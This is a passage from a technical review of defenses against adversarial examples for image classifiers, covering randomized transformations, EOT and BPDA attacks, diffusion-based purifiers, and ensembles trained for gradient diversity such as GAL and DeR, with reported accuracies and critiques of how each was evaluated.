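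- The networks are too small. Each output pixel depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but a random crop of a 224 × 224 picture can move content much further.
- Training may not have found the best weights.
- The networks trained on untransformed pictures, but during an attack they receive pictures that other transformations have already changed.
- The attack passes the gradient backwards through several stand-ins in a row, so one bad approximation can ruin the result.

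All the stand-ins had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, which still allows a typical difference of up to 0.1, or about 25 levels on the 0–255 scale. Even a small output error would not guarantee a good gradient.

The full and differentiable versions of BaRT were about equally robust under the best attack on each, so the non-differentiable transformations seem to have made the defense harder to test without making it much safer. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that random defenses use only differentiable transformations, so that testers can compute exact gradients.

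### A better attack on a better defense

BaRT used settings chosen by eye, so a better-tuned version might have been more robust. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore built their own defense from a pool of 33 transformations that were differentiable or had smooth replacements. They tuned it by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. One search took about two days. The final Imagenette version applied up to 14 transformations from a set of 18 and averaged the predictions for 20 transformed copies. The attacker's perturbation budget was 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

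| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Plain EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

The new attack changes four things. The first is to fix the order of the transformations within each attack step, while their strengths still vary from draw to draw. This makes the gradient less noisy but slightly biased, because each step uses only one order. With this change alone, plain EOT reduced accuracy on Imagenette from 70.79% to 51.44%.

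The attack also replaces cross-entropy by a linear loss on the averaged logits:

L = max over wrong classes j of Fⱼ − F_y

where F is the list of averaged logits and y is the correct class. As long as the same wrong class stays in front, this loss is linear in F, so the sampled gradient is unbiased. After 800 steps with 10 draws each, accuracy was 58.26% with this loss and 65.06% with cross-entropy on the averaged probabilities. Plain EOT left 71.70%, but it was the only attack in the comparison that didn't fix the order, so the loss doesn't account for all of that gap.

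The third change comes from research on transfer attacks. Each random draw turns the classifier into a slightly different network, and the perturbation has to work on draws the attacker never sampled. Sitawarin and colleagues tried four techniques for making adversarial examples transfer between networks, and only the skip gradient method helped in every setting. ResNets contain skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The method halves the gradient flowing through the blocks, so the gradient through the skip connections counts for more. This lowered accuracy after 800 steps from 58.26% to 51.68%.

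The last change is momentum, which keeps a running total of past gradients:

v ← μ · v + sign(G)

Here G is the current gradient estimate and μ is below 1. With μ = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still has 35% of its original weight, so each step uses information from many earlier draws without extra computation. Because the best value of μ varied between settings, the attack uses AggMo, an optimiser that averages several running totals (six here) with different values of μ. The optimiser was the largest single improvement. AggMo without the new loss lowered accuracy to 23%, while the new loss and the skip gradient method without momentum lowered it only to 51%.

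### Noise as the explanation

Sitawarin and colleagues explain these results by the variance of the gradient. For a smooth, convex problem, the error of a gradient method after T steps is of the order

1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures the noise in each gradient. Averaging n draws divides σ by √n, so the second term becomes σ/√(nT) and depends only on the total number of draws. An attack on a neural network is not a convex problem, so this is only a guide, but it matches the slow progress they observed. Their best attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, whereas ten steps are often enough for a deterministic classifier.

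They measured the variance of the gradient signs, which are +1 or −1. A variance of 1 would mean the signs are as random as coin flips. Plain EOT had a variance of 0.97, which means a single draw agrees with the average direction on roughly 59% of pixels. Fixing the order of the transformations reduced the variance to 0.94, or about 62% agreement. These small differences matter because they add up over many pixels and steps. Across the losses and transfer techniques they compared, attacks with lower variance were stronger.

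Plain EOT probably has another problem besides noise. After 200 steps, accuracy was 74.81% with 5 draws per step, 74.46% with 10 and 76.06% with 20, so quadrupling the draws did not improve the attack. With the linear loss, accuracy fell from 70.67% to 62.48% as the draws increased from 5 to 20. This suggests that following the average loss also took the attack in a less useful direction, which more samples can't correct. Testers therefore can't conclude that an attack has converged just because more draws leave accuracy unchanged.

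On Imagenette, plain EOT was such a weak attack that it would have put the defense's robust accuracy at 71%, when the true figure was at most about 6%. On CIFAR-10, plain EOT came within four points of the better attack. A tester who ran only plain EOT could not have known whether a better attack would lower the measured accuracy a little or a lot.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested each group of transformations alone. On Imagenette, accuracy under attack was highest with random noise, at 8.35%, followed by lossy compression at 3.56% and geometric changes at 0.83%. It was zero with blurring, colour changes, edge detection and stylisation.

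### Why AutoAttack misleads here

AutoAttack did worse than plain EOT on both datasets, partly because it usually stops attacking an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong. Against a randomized defense, that first error may come from an unlucky draw, so the attacker should continue until most draws give the wrong label.

Sitawarin and colleagues checked whether the counting rule alone explained AutoAttack's weak result. When they counted a picture as broken after a single error at any point in the attack, AutoAttack still left 77.34% accuracy on Imagenette, more than plain EOT left under the stricter rule. AutoAttack's "random" mode, designed for randomised classifiers, runs two versions of PGD with 20 draws per step. It was even weaker. When they reran the defense on its adversarial pictures, accuracy was 88.62%, almost the same as with no attack.

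Researchers still rely on this mode. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it to report 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomized defense with 86.81% clean accuracy. As further support, the paper shows that accuracy keeps falling as PGD takes more steps and that Square Attack is less successful than the gradient-based attacks. These are reasonable checks for gradient masking, but they can't establish that the defense is as robust as reported, though it may be. Plain EOT on the Imagenette defense also became stronger with more steps, lowering accuracy from 82.34% after 50 steps to 71.70% after 800, which was still far from the true figure.

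### Training against the attack

Sitawarin and colleagues then combined their defense with adversarial training. They produced the training examples by running the new attack for 50 steps, about five times the usual number.

| Defense | Clean, Imagenette | Attacked, Imagenette | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Attacked, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
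| The same, with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Method of Mądry and colleagues, no transformations | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES, no transformations | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |

On Imagenette, the training barely helped. The attack needs over 1,000 steps to become effective, so 50 steps produced weak examples, and the classifier learned to resist only those. Training with 1,000-step attacks might work, but Sitawarin and colleagues lacked the compute to try it. The noise that slows attacks therefore also makes it harder to train against them. On CIFAR-10 the gain was substantial, but both deterministic methods were still more robust and had slightly higher clean accuracy.

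Adversarial training is easier when the transformations are fixed. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, averaged a classifier's outputs over eight fixed crops of each CIFAR-10 picture and trained it on perturbations that raised the total loss across the crops. With no random draws, a seven-step attack was enough for training. Accuracy under seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255 was 54.4%, compared with 49.7% for ordinary adversarial training. The gain depended on attacking the crops jointly. When they trained on attacks against individual crops of MNIST digits, robustness was about the same as without crops.

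### What if the attacker knew the draws?

EOT looks for a perturbation that works on average, but the system classifies a picture using particular random draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) argues that EOT is therefore a kind of transfer attack, from the average system to the system with those particular draws. Liu and Wei tested this on diffusion purifiers by using the same random noise in the attack and the test.

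The CIFAR-10 purifier classified about 86% of clean pictures correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with fresh noise at each step, 59.3% with EOT, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. An ImageNet purifier attacked with BPDA gradients at ε = 4/255 scored 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5% in the same three settings. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were only weakly correlated, which explains the gap. Perturbations built for different noise had a correlation of 0.08, and EOT raised the correlation with the best perturbation for the actual noise only to 0.17.

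Liu and Wei call the accuracy that remains under fixed noise genuine and attribute the rest to gradient masking. The fixed-noise figure is useful because it shows what the purifier would achieve without randomness, but attributing all the remaining accuracy to gradient masking goes too far. In the usual white-box setting, the attacker doesn't know the test-time noise, and some pictures may have no single perturbation that works for most draws. For such pictures, the randomness provides real protection as long as the draws stay secret. How much of the gap appears real depends on the strength of the tester's attack. Against another purifier, which uses a discrete diffusion model, the exact-gradient attack of Du and colleagues, with 20 draws per step, reduced accuracy to 35.29%. The two systems differ, but this suggests that a better EOT attack can remove much of the apparent benefit.

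The mismatch that Liu and Wei describe largely disappears if the operator averages over many replicates, because the system's output is then close to the average that EOT targets. If the system uses a single draw, the attacker can retry. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that randomness can make a defense more vulnerable to repeated attempts and is often unnecessary for its robustness. It recommends that designers who use randomness also test a deterministic version of the defense.

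## Why do fidelity and diversity pull against each other?

Pang and colleagues offer one explanation for why BPDA works against many reconstructions and EOT works against many random transformations. A reconstruction has to stay close to its input for the classifier to work, so an attacker can treat the reconstruction step as the identity function and use the classifier's own gradient. Rotations, shifts and blurs change the picture more, but Pang and colleagues argue that they add little variety to the gradients, so the average gradient still points towards the decision boundary. On this view, a defense needs transformations whose gradients point in different directions, but making the gradients differ more also makes the outputs less faithful to the input.

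A function can stay close to its input and still have a useless derivative, so the claim about reconstructions isn't strictly true. Whether the claim about random transformations holds depends on how much variety a defense needs.

### How much disagreement would help?

Suppose a defense averages the classifier's scores over N transformed copies. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the i-th copy's score with respect to the original picture, scaled to length 1, and let c be the average cosine between pairs of these gradients. Squaring the mean gradient gives N terms equal to 1 and N(N − 1) terms that average c, so

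‖(1/N) · Σᵢ gᵢ‖ = √( (1 + (N − 1)c) / N )

Under an L2 budget, this length is the fraction of the attack's strength that remains after averaging. A perturbation of size ε can shift a single copy's score by at most ε, and the average score across all copies by at most ε times this length.

| Average cosine c | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
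| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | impossible | impossible |

The average cosine c is never below −1/(N − 1), because a length can't be the square root of a negative number. For two gradients this limit is −1, which allows them to oppose each other completely, but for ten it is about −0.11. With a large family of transformations, a designer can therefore at best get gradients that are nearly perpendicular on average.

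Even a much weakened attack can often fool an undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 change of only 0.30 to 0.43 to fool the CIFAR-10 classifiers in their tests of MagNet and APE-GAN. A budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of 1.74, four to six times as much. As a rough estimate, averaging would therefore have to cut the attack to between a quarter and a sixth of its strength to make a typical picture safe. That requires a cosine of about −0.9 between the gradients of two transformations, or an average cosine below about 0.06 in a large family. Even two transformations with perpendicular gradients leave the attack at 71% of its strength.

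Cosines are also a poor guide to attack strength under the L-infinity budgets that most tests use. Two gradients that involve entirely different pixels are perpendicular, but the attacker can follow both in full because the budget limits each pixel separately. Two gradients that put equal weight on every pixel and agree in sign on half of them are also perpendicular, but the attack loses half its strength.

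The formula describes only the slopes at one point. Suppose an attacker can move a picture by an amount a along some direction, and the two copies have scores 1 + a − 2a² and 1 − a − 2a². At a = 0 the slopes are +1 and −1, so c is −1 and the mean gradient is zero. But at a = 1.1 both scores are negative, −0.32 and −2.52, so both copies get the wrong label. PGD would find this point after a small random first step, because the average score, 1 − 2a², falls in both directions from a = 0.

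### How diverse are ordinary random transformations?

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* measured the spread of each gradient component across random draws and found that defenses with a larger spread resisted PGD better. With Gaussian noise or dropout, the gradients clustered around a single value and the defense had little effect. But a large spread can also mean that each draw is a noisy estimate of the same useful direction, which EOT can recover.

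In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) removed EOT from earlier successful attacks and reran them with a single random draw at each step. The table gives the number of gradients computed per picture.

| Defense | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations of Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
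| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

They also tried random rotation by up to 90 degrees in either direction, which changes a picture drastically. An attack of 50 steps with one draw each fooled an ImageNet classifier every time at ε = 8/255, as did an attack of ten steps with five draws each. An attack with many steps averages the gradient over time, so these attacks were still a weak form of EOT. But if 50 to 1,000 draws were enough, the gradients must have been fairly similar across draws, which supports Pang and colleagues' claim about ordinary transformations.

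EOT became worthwhile only with stronger randomness. When the defense added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, 1,000 attack steps with one draw each produced the attacker's chosen label in 34.8% of cases. Using the same number of gradients in 100 steps with ten draws each raised this to 40.3%.

### Teaching the classifier to ignore the defense

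Gao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning the classifier on transformed pictures, the usual remedy for lost clean accuracy, undoes the defense. Training aims to make the classifier invariant, meaning that

f(t(x; θ)) = f(x) for every draw θ and every input x

If this held exactly, the two sides would be the same function of x, so they would have the same gradient. Every draw would then give the attacker the same direction, so c would be 1 and the defense would do nothing.

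They illustrate the steps in between with a one-dimensional example. Inputs from two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier answers by the sign of x. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The classifier then learns to subtract the mean of 1, and finally the system takes a majority vote over many draws. For σ = 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

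| Stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of initially correct inputs that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, classifier adapted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| The same, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues use the last column as their measure of robustness. It rises when the defense is added and falls as the classifier recovers its clean accuracy, and they prove that this trade-off holds throughout their example. The defense never improved accuracy under attack over all inputs, which is the usual measure of robustness. The random shift makes the classifier fail on many inputs near the boundary, and the inputs it still gets right tend to be the easy ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge something close to this in a blog post, *Can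 stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), attributing the observed robustness to errors that the defense introduces.

They then tested real networks on Imagenette at ε = 8/255, applying up to six BaRT transformations to each picture and taking a majority vote over 500 draws. Fine-tuning on transformed pictures raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. When they used Gaussian noise instead of BaRT, at noise levels of 0.3 or more, an attacker could hardly ever force a chosen label before fine-tuning but could do so much more often afterwards.

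These comparisons have the same weakness as the one-dimensional example, because an untargeted attack counts as a success only if the system labeled the picture correctly beforehand. A classifier that hasn't adapted to the noise gets fewer pictures right, and those are probably the hardest to attack. The BaRT result after fine-tuning doesn't have this weakness, because clean accuracy is above 90% and nearly every attack succeeds, which leaves almost no robust accuracy.

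The argument assumes that the classifier ignores the transformation on every input, including attacked ones, but fine-tuning trains it to do so only on natural pictures. Gao and colleagues point out this gap as an opportunity, since a defense could in principle change the labels of attacked pictures without changing those of natural ones. They also suggest splitting a task into parts that an attacker would have to fool separately, such as the frequency bands of a speech recording.

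### Noise level as the same dial

Designers of diffusion purifiers expect denoising to remove the perturbation and preserve natural content. But the amount of noise a purifier adds works much like the strength of a random transformation.

*DiffAttack* reports that on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls steadily as the purifier adds more noise, while accuracy under attack is highest at a moderate noise level. This is because the attack succeeds easily when there is little noise, while a system with a lot of noise misclassifies too many images even without an attack.

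*LoRID* (2024) supports both sides of the trade-off with theorems. As the number of noise steps grows, the difference between the distributions of clean and attacked images disappears, but the reconstruction error of an individual image has a lower bound for any purifier of this type. The bound depends on how the purifier applies the noise. Several short rounds of adding and removing noise can give a much smaller error than one long round with the same total number of steps, so the trade-off between the two goals is not fixed.

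The noise could protect the classifier by erasing the perturbation, which would make every gradient short, or by scattering the gradients, so that each is long but they point in different directions. Only the second effect is diversity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two effects in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*.

### Does the robustness come from denoising or from randomness?

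Liu and colleagues compared two purifiers on CIFAR-10. One uses the DDPM sampler, which adds fresh noise at every reverse step. The other uses DDIM, which adds noise only at the start and then denoises deterministically. They attacked each with PGD at ε = 8/255, and in some tests they gave the attack the random numbers the purifier would draw.

An attacker who knew the initial noise could defeat DDIM almost completely, while DDPM kept much of its robustness. DDPM lost most of it only when the attacker also knew the noise in the reverse steps. These results suggest that the initial noise does not simply wash out the perturbation, because then the attacker should have done about equally well against both purifiers. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores under full knowledge of the noise.

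| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Noise unknown, 20 steps, 10 draws | Noise unknown, 200 steps, 20 draws | Noise known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 85.94% | 47.27% | 41.02% | 16.8% |
| DDIM | 88.38% | 42.19% | 36.23% | 4.98% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers rely mainly on randomness and are poor at removing perturbations. Maps of the loss support this conclusion. The loss rises steeply in the direction suited to the noise actually drawn, but only gently along the average direction that EOT finds. The individual gradients are therefore large and point in different directions, so these purifiers are diverse in the sense used here, with a clean accuracy of 86% to 88%. This is evidence that a faithful reconstruction need not leave the attacker's gradient intact.

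As with Liu and Wei's results, a better EOT attack would probably remove some of this benefit. Both purifiers lost about six points when the attacker took more steps and draws.

Extra randomness also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. DDPM was five points more robust than DDIM, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. When Liu and colleagues added another source of noise to DiffPure's reverse steps, DiffPure became more robust but its clean accuracy fell slightly.

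They also tried to improve the denoising itself by fine-tuning the diffusion model on images with adversarial perturbations, which they had first reshaped to statistically resemble Gaussian noise. Under the stronger attack, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 48.93% to 55.76%, while its clean accuracy went from 89.26% to 89.94%, so the gain in robustness did not reduce fidelity. They kept the classifier fixed, and the tuned diffusion model also helped other classifiers not used in the tuning.

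The benefit under known noise is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues report a significant benefit, but Hoang and colleagues list 17.09% for the tuned DDPM purifier, almost the same as before tuning, and 39.16% for the tuned DDIM purifier. These two entries may be swapped.

### A purifier without randomness

PurSAMERE, the purifier that Hoang and colleagues designed, removes randomness altogether. It starts from a score network s, which estimates the direction in which images become more probable, and computes

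R(x) = average over z of ‖z + σ · s(x + σz)‖²

Here z is Gaussian noise, and −σ · s is the network's estimate of that noise. R(x) is the average error of the estimate, which tends to be small for natural images and larger for attacked ones. The defense searches within an L2 distance ρ of the input for an image with a low R. It also requires R to stay low in a small neighbourhood of that image, to avoid narrow dips caused only by the network's errors. The noise samples come from fixed seeds that the attacker knows, so the attacker doesn't need EOT.

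A single deterministic function has only one gradient, so it has no diversity. Yet changing ρ appears to produce a similar trade-off. The figures are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Search radius ρ | Clean accuracy | Grey-box PGD | BPDA with the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

Raising the radius ρ from 2 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points and appears to raise robust accuracy by 21 points. The grey-box results cast doubt on that gain. Even the smallest radius is large enough to undo a perturbation of 8/255, and a larger radius only lowers accuracy against a grey-box attacker. The gain appears only under BPDA with the identity, which may approximate the purifier less well when the purifier can move the image further. Part of the trade-off could therefore come from the attack weakening as ρ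 grows.

Hoang and colleagues did not test PurSAMERE with a white-box attack that uses exact gradients. Such an attack had completely defeated DISCO, another reconstruction defense that withstood BPDA. The test looks feasible, because PurSAMERE's search takes 232 steps and Du and colleagues used checkpointing to differentiate through a 1,500-step walk. PurSAMERE is also not strictly a plug-in, because its classifier was trained on purified images. The fixed seeds remove one source of misleading results, but the 69% is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

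### More noise or more careful preservation?

Other recent designs try to get more from the same exchange. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add far more noise than DiffPure and then steer the result back towards the input. To avoid restoring the perturbation, as GDMP's guidance did, they ask for an output that is neither too near the input nor too far from it:

κ_min < ‖x̂ − x‖ < κ_max

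To do this, they choose a target at a random distance between the two limits, in a random direction from the input. Each reverse step mixes the usual denoising with a pull towards this target. The pull weakens as the noise falls, and stops before the end to avoid bringing the perturbation back. The reverse steps also add fresh noise.

The defense has a reported accuracy of 44.23% under AutoAttack on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, 2.07 points above the best earlier result. It takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's purifier. Because the process has at most 38 steps, an attacker can also backpropagate through the whole defense, so the evaluation doesn't depend on surrogates. But AutoAttack is often weaker than PGD with EOT against randomized defenses, and the two-point lead is small and relies on figures copied from other papers.

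The large amount of noise and the early stop probably remove the perturbation, rather than the ring between the two limits. In a space with 196,608 dimensions, the size of a 256 × 256 colour picture, a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to any given perturbation. A random offset of length r typically moves the target only r/443 along the attacker's direction, so the target still contains nearly the whole perturbation. The accompanying theorem is also weak at the inner edge. For 38 steps, it guarantees only a probability of at least 0.5% that the output stays outside κ_min.

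Dou and colleagues start instead from what a purifier should preserve, which they take to be the relations between patches of a picture rather than the distances between pixels. Their method, AMRM-Pure, adjusts the input until a masked autoencoder's attention stabilizes. They prove that the autoencoder's reconstruction error on attacked pictures grows with the change in its attention weights. Because these weights are sensitive to perturbations, the method might act mainly on attacked pictures, as Gao and colleagues recommend.

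An attacker who knows the method can look for perturbations that barely change the attention. The theorems do not rule these out. Their lower bound on the change in attention is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying the shift in the model's features by a matrix, so the bound is zero for any shift that the matrix maps to zero. Dou and colleagues report the best results to date on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and improve the method further by fine-tuning the purifier with a classification loss.

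### A law or a regularity?

The trade-off is nearly unavoidable if fidelity means keeping every pixel close to its original value, but it may not be under other definitions. With a linear classifier, for example, a reconstruction that changes each pixel by less than half the attacker's per-pixel budget can't fully cancel the attack.

If fidelity means only that the classifier still gives the right label, no such law holds. A plug-in could run the most robust classifier on RobustBench, then replace the input with a stock photograph of whatever class that classifier chose. The original classifier would label the photograph correctly, so the system would be as accurate as the robust classifier, with or without an attack, and better than any well-tested purifier. This plug-in would have no practical use, because the operator could use the robust classifier directly. But it shows that plug-ins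 face no stricter limit than robust classifiers do in general, and that robustness doesn't require diversity, since the stock photograph usually stays the same when the input changes slightly.

Published results suggest that the trade-off is a tendency with exceptions. In the tests of Liu and colleagues, DiffPure beat the smaller DDPM purifier on both clean accuracy (89.26% against 85.94%) and accuracy under the weaker attack (55.96% against 47.27%), with the same classifier and the same amount of added noise. When they cut the DDPM purifier from 100 reverse steps to 5, clean accuracy fell to 49.51% and robust accuracy to 21.78%. A poor reconstruction lowers both accuracies, and the trade-off appears only when designers tune a purifier that already works well. The severity of the trade-off also varies with the data. The random transformation defense of Sitawarin and colleagues kept far more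 of its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than on Imagenette.

For a defense that averages several transformed copies, a linear classifier shows how much the copies' gradients can conflict without hurting accuracy. Every copy's score has to respond to the features that distinguish, say, cats from dogs. If each unit gradient has a component a along the direction of those features, the mean gradient can't be shorter than a, but the remaining components can cancel without affecting the response to the features. With a = 0.2, two gradients could have a cosine as low as −0.92, which by the rough estimate above would be enough to protect many CIFAR-10 pictures. The linear case doesn't rule out a faithful and diverse defense, but it gives no method for training one on real networks, which Pang and colleagues tried to do.

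## Can reconstructors be trained to give conflicting gradients?

Rotations, shifts and other standard transformations tend to have similar attack gradients. Pang and colleagues therefore trained two reconstructors to have different gradients. They took the idea and much of the loss function from research on ensembles, which combine the outputs of several classifiers for the same picture.

### Gradient alignment in ensembles

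Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) observed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* that an attacker has to fool several members of an ensemble at once, which is harder if the members' loss gradients point in different directions. They therefore trained the members together and penalised similar gradients.

Let ∇Jₐ be the input gradient of member a's loss. The similarity of two members is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

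cos(∇Jₐ, ∇J_b) = ⟨∇Jₐ, ∇J_b⟩ / (‖∇Jₐ‖ · ‖∇J_b‖)

Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted to reduce the highest cosine among all pairs, but gradient descent minimises a maximum slowly. They used a smooth substitute, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(∇Jₐ, ∇J_b) ), summed over all pairs a < b

The training loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus λ · GAL, with λ = 0.5. GAL only loosely approximates the maximum cosine. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so training weights the most similar pair at most e² (about 7.4) times as heavily as the least similar one.

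The method also needs a suitable activation function. The common ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, which leaves many zeros in the input gradient and little signal for GAL. Kariyappa and Qureshi instead used leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for those inputs. They also trained on noisy copies of the pictures so that the gradients would differ near natural pictures as well as at them.

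They tested only transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a separate ensemble with the same architecture and data. The table shows their results for ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
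| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| With GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| On adversarial examples made for another network | 87.9% | 65.9% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% |

GAL helped a lot, but training on another network's adversarial examples helped more and reduced clean accuracy less. At ε = 0.09, the ensemble trained with GAL alone kept 11.7% accuracy.

A white-box attacker has the target's gradients and can follow their mean. Even with five perpendicular gradients, this retains 45% of the attack's strength under an L2 budget. Pang and colleagues later trained GAL ensembles of three networks for comparison and attacked them with full knowledge at ε = 8/255. Accuracy was between 1.2% and 7.7% on CIFAR-10 and at most 2.0% on SVHN, a dataset of digits in street photographs. GAL therefore protects mainly against attackers who lack the gradients.

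According to *LOTOS* (2024), later research suggested that misaligned gradients are not enough and that they must also change slowly as the input changes. For example, the two curved scores described earlier had exactly opposed slopes at the starting point, but both fell below zero a short distance away.

### How other diverse ensembles failed

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses, three of them ensembles. GAL was not among the thirteen, but the ensemble results show how much researchers can overestimate the value of diversity when they test against a weak attack.

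The defense in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) trains the members of an ensemble to agree on the right class but disagree about the wrong ones. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at the small budget of ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that at ε = 0.02 its reported accuracy was higher than that of a leading adversarially trained network (30.4% against 27.8%), which seemed unlikely. PGD had also been weaker than a nearly identical attack that starts from the original picture instead of a random point. Both attacks had used ten steps of ε/10, which is just enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, but not enough to move it from a random start on one side of that value to the edge on the other side.

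They then improved the attack one change at a time.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving pictures | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

The added attack, by Brendel and Bethge, starts from a heavily altered picture that the system already gets wrong. It then moves along the decision boundary towards the original picture.

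Each member of another ensemble made a different yes-or-no prediction about the class, and the ensemble chose the class that best matched the pattern of predictions. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57% at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square, so 40% was a clear sign that the attack had failed. The code computed logarithms in a way that lost numerical precision and ruined the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues removed these computations, changed the loss and tried every wrong class as a target, which reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 to under 5%.

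The remaining ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that compute with very few bits. A 100-step PGD attack on the average of the three networks' probabilities reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

### Diversity-enhanced reconstruction

Pang and colleagues moved the diversity from the classifiers into the plug-in. Their defense, Diversity-enhanced Reconstruction (DeR), uses two small U-Nets, t₁ and t₂. Each receives the picture's three colour channels together with three channels that hold its frequency spectrum. A fast Fourier transform computes the spectrum, which describes the picture as a sum of waves. The unchanged classifier f processes both outputs, and the system averages the results:

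F(x) = ½ · [ f(t₁(x)) + f(t₂(x)) ]

During training, one U-Net learns to rotate the picture by −10 degrees and the other by +10 degrees. If r₁ and r₂ are the true rotations, the reconstruction loss is

L_r = ‖t₁(x) − r₁(x)‖₂ + ‖t₂(x) − r₂(x)‖₂

and the diversity loss is

L_d = log[ exp(cos(∇t₁, ∇t₂)) + Σ exp(cos(∇tᵢ, ∇rⱼ)) ], summed over i, j = 1, 2

The cosine between ∇t₁ and ∇t₂ is included in the loss to make the two reconstructors' gradients differ. The other four cosines make each reconstructor's gradient differ from those of both rotations, to make the rotations less useful to an attacker. The full loss is L_r + λ · L_d, where λ sets the trade-off between fidelity and diversity. Pang and colleagues normally used λ = 1.5.

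This loss does not involve the classifier, so one pair of reconstructors can work with several classifiers. The test classifiers were trained on randomly rotated images, which explains why a 10-degree rotation reduces clean accuracy only slightly. Gao and colleagues argue that training a classifier to ignore a transformation undoes the defense, which implies that the rotations themselves should offer almost no protection here.

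How well the reconstructor preserved the picture depended on its architecture. Removing the frequency channels raised the final training loss and lowered clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues also tried an autoencoder three times the size of the U-Net, but its pictures were so poor that the classifiers' accuracy on them fell from roughly 70% to 20% as λ rose from 0 to just 0.1.

### What the diversity loss rewards

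A reconstructor outputs a picture, so its derivative is a Jacobian, which the designers have to reduce to a vector before computing a cosine similarity. Pang and colleagues describe the derivative of the identity function as an array of ones with the same shape as the picture, which suggests that their ∇tᵢ is the gradient of the sum of all output values. An attacker instead needs the gradient of the classifier's loss, which weights each output value differently.

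These two gradients can behave very differently. Suppose t₁ leaves two pixels (x₁, x₂) unchanged, while t₂ outputs (x₁ − x₂, 0). The outputs sum to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, whose gradients are perpendicular, so the pair would score as diverse under the loss. But a classifier that subtracts the second pixel from the first computes x₁ − x₂ in both cases, so the attacker's gradients through t₁ and t₂ are identical and the diversity provides no defense.

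Pang and colleagues justify leaving out the classifier by assuming that its gradient is about the same at tᵢ(x) as at x. This assumption is doubtful when t rotates the picture, because the pixels the classifier is sensitive to move with the content. A 10-degree rotation moves the corners of a 32 × 32 picture by almost four pixels.

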